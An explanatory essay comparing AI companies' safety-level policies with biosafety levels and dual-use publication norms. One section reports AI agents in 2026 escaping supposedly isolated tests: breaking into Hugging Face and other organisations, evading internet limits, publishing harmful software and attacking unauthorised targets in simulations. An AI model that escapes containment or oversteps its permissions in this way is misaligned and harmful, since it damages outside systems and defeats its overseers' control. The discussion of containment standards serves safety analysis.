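According to Florida State University's *BSL-4*, laboratories should also handle poorly understood close relatives of BSL-4 agents at BSL-4 until they have enough data to decide whether a lower level is adequate.

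Some biosafety specialists have moved away from numbered levels. The fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* replaces the four levels with a core set of requirements and asks laboratories to add heightened measures case by case, based on a risk assessment. It reserves maximum containment for the most dangerous work.

### What Anthropic borrowed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy paired each AI safety level's capability threshold with the safeguards a model above it would need. Testing was supposed to show when a model was about to cross a threshold. The policy addressed catastrophic risks, such as those that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

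ASL-1 covered models that plainly posed no such risk, like a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, including Claude 2, which might offer information about weapons but too unreliably to be of much use. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic set the threshold for the second condition at an overall success rate of 50% on a list of tasks.

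The policy required Anthropic to test a model during training, after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that also counts better algorithms) and at least every three months. Testers would try to get the model's best performance through extra training, tools and careful prompting, because a thief or a clever user could do the same. The level applied even if the model needed more work to reach the threshold, as long as that work cost less than 1% of what training the model had cost.

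Containment safeguards protected the stored weights. At ASL-3, they were meant to make theft unlikely by criminals and expensive even for a state. Deployment safeguards guarded against misuse by users through automated detection and tests in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. If the company could not put these safeguards in place in time, it would stop training or delay release.

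### From levels to risk reports

Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in under three years, while the American biosafety manual had no new edition between 2009 and 2020.

| Version | In force from | Main change to the levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Defines ASL-1 to ASL-3, with a promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Uses "ASL" only for sets of safeguards, no longer for models, and replaces fixed tests with a general case that a model is far enough from each threshold |
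| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pledge to pause and stops specifying safeguards for higher levels |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Redefine the thresholds for automated AI research and new biological weapons, and adjust who sees and reviews reports on risk |

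Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The change in version 2.2 came about a week earlier. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting unguarded answers, which a prompt that bypassed the safeguards would allow more readily than theft by an employee. The reasoning is plausible, but the company was writing the standard that it was about to declare it met.

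The strongest part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was its pledge to pause. The 2025 version still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed the commitment.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, so crossing one did not give it a clear case to present to other companies and governments. Federal politicians were more interested in competitiveness than safety. One company might be unable to provide the protections Anthropic had imagined for higher levels, since RAND considered its own top security level out of reach without help from national security agencies. A company that paused alone would also lose ground to less careful competitors.

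Supporters and critics of the change disagree about how firm the old pledge was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, point to a footnote that let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones. The first version limited this exception to an extreme emergency, and the second broadened it. They concede that Anthropic gave the public the impression of a binding promise and didn't correct it. Their view of version 3.0 was negative at first but became more favourable, particularly because it introduced a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, which they think help compensate for the changes. On balance, they prefer a company that admits its limits to one that leaves in place a promise it would not honour.

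The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For a model that could stand in for the rare experts able to design new ones, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request. Security against the most capable states is now a recommendation to the industry.

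Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a strong case for its safety. A model counts as "highly capable" if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the overall pace of AI progress. The company says it may also pause in other circumstances if it sees fit.

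The roadmap and the risk reports, which are due every three to six months, replace the higher levels. Anthropic now uses ASLs only to describe safeguards already in place, because it found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. WHO's biosafety specialists had moved in a similar direction, but laboratories can choose from existing measures with a long record of use.

### The levels of current models

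Anthropic's most capable models therefore have ASL-3 protections, and the company no longer has an ASL-4 standard. In June 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons. It is also getting harder to judge whether a model has reached the threshold for automated research. In February, under the old policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first such threshold, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI, relays a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of its policy by November, but this is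 weak evidence of which threshold, if any, a model has crossed.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI assigns levels separately for biology and chemistry, for hacking, and for AI that improves itself. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, which makes Critical the closer counterpart to Anthropic's containment measures.

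In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking ability, as a precaution. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, Critical. The release began two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities.

The AI and biological scales both rise with danger, but their top levels lead to quite different treatment. OpenAI's level determines which of a model's abilities the public can use and what precautions staff must take in the meantime, whereas nobody sells a BSL-4 virus with some of its properties disabled.

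### Knowing the hazard beforehand

The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, such as Marburg virus, so a laboratory can read about a pathogen before handling it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its higher AI safety levels would describe systems nobody had built, and it compared the work of defining them to building an aeroplane in flight.

When a new virus appears, biologists have to choose a containment level before anyone knows how easily it spreads. They usually start cautiously and relax the precautions when the evidence allows. Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Opus 4, and its first policy also allowed it to lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved.

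Starting at a higher containment level when in doubt is possible only if that level exists. When biologists were unsure about a relative of Marburg virus, BSL-4 laboratories already existed. Anthropic had to create the filters and security for ASL-3, and says it could not provide some of the measures it had imagined for later levels. A developer unsure how dangerous a model is may therefore have no stricter safeguards to apply.

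Testing a finished model doesn't remove all doubt either. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it cannot make a strong argument that they are safe, but passing them doesn't show that the models are dangerous. It supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Each report on a model describes only one version, so it goes out of date sooner than a summary statement about the tuberculosis bacterium, which stays useful for decades because the bacterium changes slowly.

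### Who decides the level

The most common objection to AI safety levels is that Anthropic and OpenAI write their own levels and decide when their models reach them. In biosafety, CDC and NIH, which do not sell pathogens, write the manual for laboratories they do not run. Williams and Freund say that under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework".

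Biology also relies partly on self-assessment. The university that wants to do an experiment assesses the risks itself, and it can depart from the manual if no funder or regulator insists. But its committee can't rewrite the manual, so another laboratory or an inspector can compare its choice with the same summary statement. An AI company can change its own policy, as Anthropic did in version 2.0. That version turned the threshold for autonomous copying into a checkpoint that only prompted more tests, because the company had concluded that abilities at that level did not need ASL-3 protection. The company may well have been right, but outsiders could not hold it to the original threshold.

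Companies are also hard to compare. Williams and Freund count 11 others with frameworks like Anthropic's, each using its own terms. BSL-3 means roughly the same thing in any American laboratory, but ASL-3 and High only partly overlap.

Anthropic has opened itself to more outside scrutiny. It commissions a yearly check of whether it followed its own procedures, and it shows unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Full outside review of a report is compulsory only if the company has a highly capable model and has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the report, or if the independent trust that oversees the company requests a review. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had by October 2026 questioned the method behind one of these reports while agreeing that the risk was low. Outside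 readers can evidently find faults in a company's assessment when they get enough information, although they cannot change the company's decision.

Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. It suggests auditors and standards bodies could do this by agreement until governments arrange it.

### A sealed room and a public product

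A BSL-4 laboratory is designed to contain viruses, whereas an AI company trains a model for millions of people to use, and each conversation gives someone outside the company access to some of the model's capabilities. Anthropic accounted for this difference with two groups of safeguards, but only its containment measures resemble a biosafety level. These measures apply to weights on a server, versions without safeguards and models under test, all of which the company intends to keep in-house.

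Deployment measures are more like the approval of medicines than laboratory containment. Some vaccines contain live, weakened virus, and a regulator decides whether to let the public have them by weighing trial results and side effects. A biosafety level would not settle that question. Anthropic made a similar comparison in 2023, likening its policy to safety testing before a car or an aircraft goes on sale. The name "safety level" obscures this similarity because it suggests that a higher number means stricter containment.

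Stronger physical containment would not help much with a released model, because its protection depends on filters that attackers can test as often as they like. In its policy, Anthropic says only that it expects to meet its recommended standard for known weapons, and it declines to guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

### Was a loose analogy enough?

People who defend AI safety levels can accept all these differences. Anthropic said it modeled its levels loosely on biosafety levels, and it needed only the form of an if-then commitment from biology. In such a commitment, a company says in advance which safeguards it will apply if a model can do a certain thing. Biosafety levels made this form familiar and let Anthropic act before anyone could describe the highest AI safety levels in detail.

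Some evidence supports AI safety levels. Anthropic built classifiers that block requests about weapons because its models were approaching ASL-3, and it found that it could run the classifiers at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU now require the largest developers to publish or maintain such frameworks. Rival companies and legislators probably wouldn't have copied a policy they thought useless, although they may have copied it because it was undemanding.

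Anthropic kept the commitment while the safeguards were affordable and withdrew it before reaching the levels where they would not be. This is a serious weakness because an AI company has no better-equipped facility to send its model to, and it could lose its position in the industry by pausing. In biology, a university without a BSL-4 laboratory does not work with Ebola. Its scientists collaborate with one of the few dozen institutions that have such a laboratory, or study something else, and lose some time and prestige. The rule "if dangerous, then contain" worked in biology partly because another institution could usually provide the containment.

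The argument grew sharper in late 2026. On 18 November the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", citing the dropped pledge among other things. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* lists two Nobel laureates among the signatories. Less than two weeks later, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident had prompted the delay. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) adds that the delay could last longer, and that newly trained models will not be allowed to help develop their successors for 14 days.

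So the company can pause without having pledged to, as it had said it could. But the public could not have used any threshold in its policy to predict when it would pause, and predictability was the main attraction of the levels.

### When laboratories leak

Biological containment sometimes fails. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2024) found published reports of 309 infections in laboratory workers and 16 escapes. The true numbers are certainly higher, since many laboratories never publish their accidents. Most of the infections were bacterial and affected only the worker.

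A few pathogen leaks have spread well beyond the facility where they began. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in southern England, probably through leaking drains, and infected eight farms. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried Brucella bacteria over the neighbourhood. More than 10,000 people later tested positive.

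In several accidents, the walls and ventilation worked, but staff carried a live pathogen out because they believed it was dead. In 2004, researchers in Beijing caught SARS after colleagues moved virus that they had not fully inactivated into an ordinary laboratory. Nine people fell ill, and one, the mother of a researcher, died. In June 2014, a CDC laboratory at BSL-3 treated anthrax samples without killing all the bacteria and sent them to laboratories with less protection, potentially exposing dozens of employees. None became ill. CDC closed the laboratory and temporarily stopped all transfers from its high-containment facilities.

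For over a decade, the US Army shipped live anthrax that it believed was dead. A commercial laboratory discovered the error in May 2015, when it found live anthrax in a sample from the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. A Pentagon review that July counted 86 laboratories that had received such shipments, including some abroad, and later counts were much higher. When investigators tested the 33 batches Dugway still had, more than half contained live spores. Staff had irradiated the spores and checked small samples, but nobody had established how much radiation was enough or how many samples they needed to check.

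### When agents leave their tests

The AI accidents of 2026 began with a similar belief. Developers test the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that can use software on their own, by giving them a practice target inside an isolated environment. On several occasions, developers believed the environment was isolated when it was not.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents probably were. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying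 mainly to find out how the test would score them.

OpenAI contained the agents, suspended some of its training for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Despite these measures, on 20 September an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

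Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. The Anadolu Agency reported that three models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April, and that harmful software published by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic said it had set up the tests wrongly. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Security firms such as Irregular run some hacking tests for developers, so the developer and the firm may each assume that the other has checked that the test environment is isolated. Anthropic halted its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

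A misconfigured test resembles a shipment of live anthrax in that somebody trusted a safeguard without checking it. Unlike spores, which stay in a parcel until someone opens it, these agents then searched for ways to reach their goals and, at OpenAI, worked together. An infected laboratory monkey might be a better comparison, since it can bite, escape and open a badly designed latch. Biologists have separate containment levels for work with animals for roughly this reason.

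The importance of the models' behaviour is disputed. thezvi reports that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not a sign of misaligned goals, and that it later retreated from this. If the letter was right, better isolation is enough, but if the models also tended to go beyond their instructions, a test environment needs to contain a model that tries to escape.

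A later experiment supports the second view. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, by The Next Web, describes AISI's tests of Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets it did not have permission to attack, although nobody had asked it to. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. The attacks were simulated, so they harmed no real systems. The public cannot use the version tested, but companies test this kind of version internally.

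### Standards for test facilities

Nobody has yet written the equivalent of a biosafety manual for AI testing. The closest is RAND's security levels, which cover only theft. A test environment also has to prevent an AI agent from escaping. High-containment laboratories treat theft and escape as separate problems, using locks and guards against intruders and inward airflow against leaks.

The proposals so far are mostly about who should check a company and when. After announcing the delay, Amodei called for a law under which developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators or licensed third parties would test it. Regulators could block internal use as well as release, Mathur reports, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has also moved its most sensitive models to highly restricted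 computing clusters. This is a kind of building standard, but Anthropic designed it for itself and mainly to prevent theft.

A facility standard for AI testing could set the level of isolation according to both the model and the task, as the biosafety manual does for tuberculosis specimens and cultures. A strong model needs little containment when answering written questions but a great deal when practising attacks on a network. The standard could require someone other than the test's designers to confirm that the environment has no route to real systems. BSL-3 laboratories have to verify their facilities before they open and every year afterwards, but an AI test would need the check before each run because an engineer can change a network setting in a minute. The standard could also require a named person with the power to stop a run, and monitoring from outside the environment, where the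 agent cannot interfere.

Testing AI models under strict containment would have drawbacks. Some tests need internet access to be realistic, and an agent that can tell it is in a sealed simulation may behave better than it would elsewhere. Small testing firms and universities might not be able to afford the strictest facilities, which would leave more of the testing to the companies that make the models. Biologists accepted the same tradeoff with BSL-4, and the work that requires it takes place in a few dozen buildings worldwide.

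Most of these objections apply to the strictest level, not the basic check, which would cost little and might have prevented the incidents that Anthropic attributed to misconfiguration. The standard could begin as advice rather than law, as the first CDC and NIH biosafety manual did. AISI or CAISI, which already test models for several companies, could publish it. Companies whose own agents broke into other firms in 2026 would have some reason to follow it, but advice would not bind a developer that decided isolation was slowing it down.

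## Withholding dangerous information

A laboratory can contain a virus and still publish instructions for making it. Biologists have argued for decades about when to withhold dangerous details from a paper. AI companies now face similar decisions about training methods, model weights, test results and the answers their models give.

### What makes information hazardous

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the risks of spreading true information partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard is specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. For example, a capable team that learns a fission bomb is possible may work out how to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which publicly known facts would be most useful for doing harm. Attackers have a vast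 number of options to search, so a report that ranks a country's weaknesses can save them work even if every fact in it is public.

Bostrom also classified hazards by whom they hurt. Information that strengthens an enemy is an enemy hazard, and information that helps a rival firm copy a product is an intellectual property hazard. A company that keeps a training method secret may be worried about either, and outsiders often can't tell which.

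Trying to suppress information can draw more attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Biologists and security researchers adapted the idea to their own field. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the right degree of secrecy depends on who might misuse a finding. If the likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, publishing an easily discovered fact does little harm, because those states probably know it already. But if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, the same fact could help many of them past an obstacle they could not have overcome alone.

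The hazard also depends on what else is public. Most biological weapons would require many separate pieces of knowledge, which Lewis and colleagues compare to the pieces of a puzzle. The hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to publish, and it may be a laboratory technique rather than a striking result. A piece can also become more dangerous over time, as the smallpox genome did once laboratories could build viruses from purchased DNA. Lewis and colleagues advise scientists who are unsure about a hazard to lean towards caution, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. When scientists disclose something, they should choose the form that gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers.

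### How one person can undo everyone's restraint

If a hundred scientists know a dangerous result and 99 keep quiet, the result still gets out. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even if nobody is careless or selfish. Suppose that N researchers each publish if they believe that publication would do more good than harm. If it would in fact do harm, and each has a probability p of misjudging this, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

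P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the harm is as large as the typical error in the researchers' estimates (one standard deviation), each researcher has about a 16% chance of publishing. The probability that at least one of them publishes is about 50% with four researchers and 82% with ten.

The calculation assumes that the researchers make mistakes independently. Colleagues who trained together and read the same journals probably share some mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of people who know.

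Bostrom and colleagues suggest that researchers in this position discuss the decision, defer to the group, or demand stronger evidence of benefit before acting alone. In one of their examples, one researcher in a group of four should publish only if she estimates the net benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero. The opposite problem would arise if any one of ten reviewers could veto a paper, because the group would then suppress too much.

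Governments that knew how a hydrogen bomb worked kept the mechanism secret until the late 1970s, when staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it. The staff believed that secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny.

### Asilomar

The best-known case of scientific restraint concerned experiments, not publications. In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the resulting microbes could be dangerous. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment suited to its estimated risk, but that a few experiments should wait. NIH turned their conclusions into guidelines the next year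 and later relaxed them as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated.

*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) notes that the meeting has been widely praised as a model of self-regulation. However, the conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most relied on public funders who could enforce the meeting's decisions. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so participants did not have to consider whether a published method could help an attacker.

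### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to *Nature*.

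US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government, to review both papers. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish the findings without the details that would let someone else make the virus. Scientists with a need to know would get the full version. The journals agreed, but *Science* insisted that the government first write a plan for supplying the missing details. In January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, began what was meant to be a 60-day pause on this kind of experiment, but it lasted a year.

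In February a meeting at the World Health Organization called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of the papers, which contained more data. At the end of March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The majority explained its reasons in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). It now thought the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so nobody could quickly misuse the papers. It also thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials monitor the virus, and that other countries might cooperate less on flu if the United States appeared to be hiding useful findings. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data would directly enable misuse. They doubted that surveillance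 laboratories could use the data soon and feared that attention to these mutations would distract from others that might arise in nature.

Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp a more practical explanation. No good international system existed for sending the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. The board had originally recommended a compromise between full publication and secrecy, but nobody could carry it out. In its March report, the board called for a secure way to share sensitive findings.

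The Dutch government instead required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*. A minister granted it in April 2012, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), and the paper appeared in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013. Two years later an appeal court annulled that ruling because the government had granted the licence, so there had been no case to decide, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The courts therefore did not settle whether export controls can apply to a scientific manuscript.

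Most journals were no better prepared than the government. Holtcamp describes a survey in which only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers.

### The horsepox paper

The team that built horsepox virus from purchased DNA initiated much of the review of its work. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, say they obtained their institution's approvals and a legal opinion, informed WHO, and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the horsepox paper. *PLOS ONE* also had a dual-use committee review the paper before publishing it, with highly detailed methods, in January 2018.

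Noyce and Evans defended publication by arguing that talented scientists don't need a blueprint and that everyone else would lack the training, inside knowledge and equipment to follow one. They pointed out that methods sections leave out details that experts already know. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall agreed in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such work would remain technically hard after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of attackers.

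Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, replied that the horsepox paper made smallpox easier to create and that its claimed benefits did not justify the risk. The main claimed benefit was a safer smallpox vaccine. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* finds the case for the vaccine weaker than it appears, and criticizes the journal's committee for not challenging the claims of the project's sponsor, Tonix Pharmaceuticals. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, added that journalists then spelled out what the method could be used for. In Bostrom's terms, the horsepox paper created a data hazard and the news coverage created an attention hazard.

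Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, with one scientist in a hundred going ahead with work that the others would have left alone. The description partly fits, but the curse assumes that everyone is acting for the common good, and here a company hoped to sell a vaccine. The horsepox paper remained in print. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, reported that hardly anyone reacted when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox.

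### From GPT-2 to restricted access

OpenAI tried to start a norm of cautious publication in AI in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text in a plausible style. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August while outside partners studied possible misuse, and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

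By then OpenAI could no longer keep a model like GPT-2 out of circulation. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, had released a copy they trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to copy the model. He decided in June not to release his version because he did not want to undermine the norm, but this made no difference once Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs.

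Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 for publicity. The absence of obvious misuse is consistent with that view, but also with the delay in releasing the full model having helped. Any protection would have been temporary, since the programmer Andrej Karpathy reproduced the full model in a day for about $670 in 2024.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their models' strongest hacking abilities to chosen organisations and verified users, and neither planned to release the weights. OpenAI had set itself a timetable for releasing GPT-2, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can widen access, keep it narrow or end it. The arrangement for Mythos Preview fits Lewis and colleagues' advice to favour defenders, although the chosen organisations' head start lasts only until an open-weight model matches the model they use.

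### Methods, weights and answers

An AI developer can publish a method, publish a model's weights, or let its model answer a question, and it keeps a different amount of control in each case. People debating openness in AI often treat these three decisions as one.

| What the developer shares | What the recipient still needs | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A method, in a paper or as code | Data, computing power and the skill to repeat the work | Nothing, although repeating the work takes others time |
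| Model weights | Chips to run the model | Nothing about copies already downloaded |
| Answers from a model on its own servers | Anything the answers leave out | Refuse the next question, close the account or change the model |

Withholding a model's weights is different from withholding the information needed to train a similar model. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but described the method well enough for others to train their own version. Many developers of open-weight models do the reverse, releasing the weights but saying little about the training data.

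The norms from the H5N1 and horsepox disputes concern methods and data in papers. They are based on the assumption that a hazard becomes public when a scientist publishes it, so an editor can stop it. A chatbot can produce a hazard that no single author published. In the puzzle that Lewis and colleagues describe, each paper contributes a harmless piece, and the public is safe partly because few people can find all the pieces and fit them together. A language model has trained on much of the published literature and can collect the relevant facts, explain the jargon, suggest which approach is most promising and help a user work out why an experiment failed.

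Lewis and colleagues listed jargon and unwritten know-how among the barriers that scientists could leave in place, and warned that these might not last. Noyce and Evans relied on the same barriers when they said that published methods omit what experts know. There is some evidence that models can now supply some of this knowledge. In 2025 researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and their partners built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. Models gave novices little help in the randomised laboratory trial, but it would be unwise to count on missing details to protect a published method for much longer.

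A journal can do nothing about a hazard that a model assembles in this way, because publishing each source may have been the right decision. Only the model's developer or operator can intervene. Chan and colleagues list measures that developers of biological models have tried, including removing sensitive data before training, making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, screening questions and outputs, and locking weights so that fine-tuning cannot easily restore what the developer removed.

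### Keeping tests and results back

A test of whether a model can help make a weapon is itself hazardous, because it contains questions about making weapons and their answers. Publishing it would help attackers learn. The questions would also end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well by remembering the answers. SecureBio and its partners therefore shared the virology questions with AI developers but did not publish them.

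In 2024, the Center for AI Safety and its partners published WMDP, a test with more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. To avoid releasing dangerous information, they wrote questions about knowledge that is related to weapons work but not directly dangerous, and removed the most sensitive ones. Any researcher can run the test, but a high score is weaker evidence that a model could help an attacker than one on a test of directly dangerous knowledge.

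Test results can be sensitive too, because an attacker could use them to choose a model. When AISI published its first tests of five leading models in May 2024, it identified the models by colour instead of name. Readers learned that some widely available models could answer expert-level questions in chemistry and biology, but they could not use the results to compare the companies or hold any of them responsible.

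### Fixing the flaw first

Software security researchers have a long-established procedure of reporting a flaw to the software's maker, waiting for a fix, often for up to 90 days, and then publishing. A group led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft adapted this procedure for biology in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They had found that DNA suppliers' software for screening orders could miss dangerous proteins that AI design tools had rewritten.

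The group tested the flaw on computers and did not make the dangerous proteins. Before publishing, it worked privately with the makers of the screening software, who improved their tools. The group used software to estimate which variants would still work as the originals did. When it repeated the test, the improved tools caught on average about 97% of the variants rated most likely to work.

*Science* then published the paper without the sensitive data and code, which the group gave to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva that works on DNA screening. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must give their name, institution and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. Those approved sign an agreement on how they will use the data. The arrangement allows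 material to be released once it is no longer dangerous. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the service running.

This is close to the mechanism that NSABB wanted in 2012 and could not find. It worked partly because only a few software makers had to act and a fix was possible, whereas nobody could have made people immune to H5N1 before Fouchier's paper appeared. Suppliers still have to install the improved screening tools, which voluntary screening does not guarantee. Similarly, only some AI flaws can be fixed before publication. A developer that learns of a way around its chatbot's safeguards can repair the chatbot before the finder publishes, but the maker of an open-weight model can't repair the copies on other people's machines.

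### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes data levels that would restrict information before anyone trains a model on it. The levels are named after biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond, so level 4 data need not come from a BSL-4 laboratory.

| Level | New data it would cover | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None required |
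| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on traits such as which species a virus infects or how long it survives outside a host, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity, hardware security keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
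| 3 | Data on transmissibility, severity, immune escape and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Data on changes that make viruses with pandemic potential spread better, cause worse disease or escape immunity | Screening of users in advance and the closest monitoring |

For levels 3 and 4, researchers would use a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data and receive only checked results. English researchers already study health records this way through OpenSAFELY, but nobody has shown that the approach works for large AI training runs. A team could train a model inside the environment but might not be allowed to take out the weights if the data were especially hazardous.

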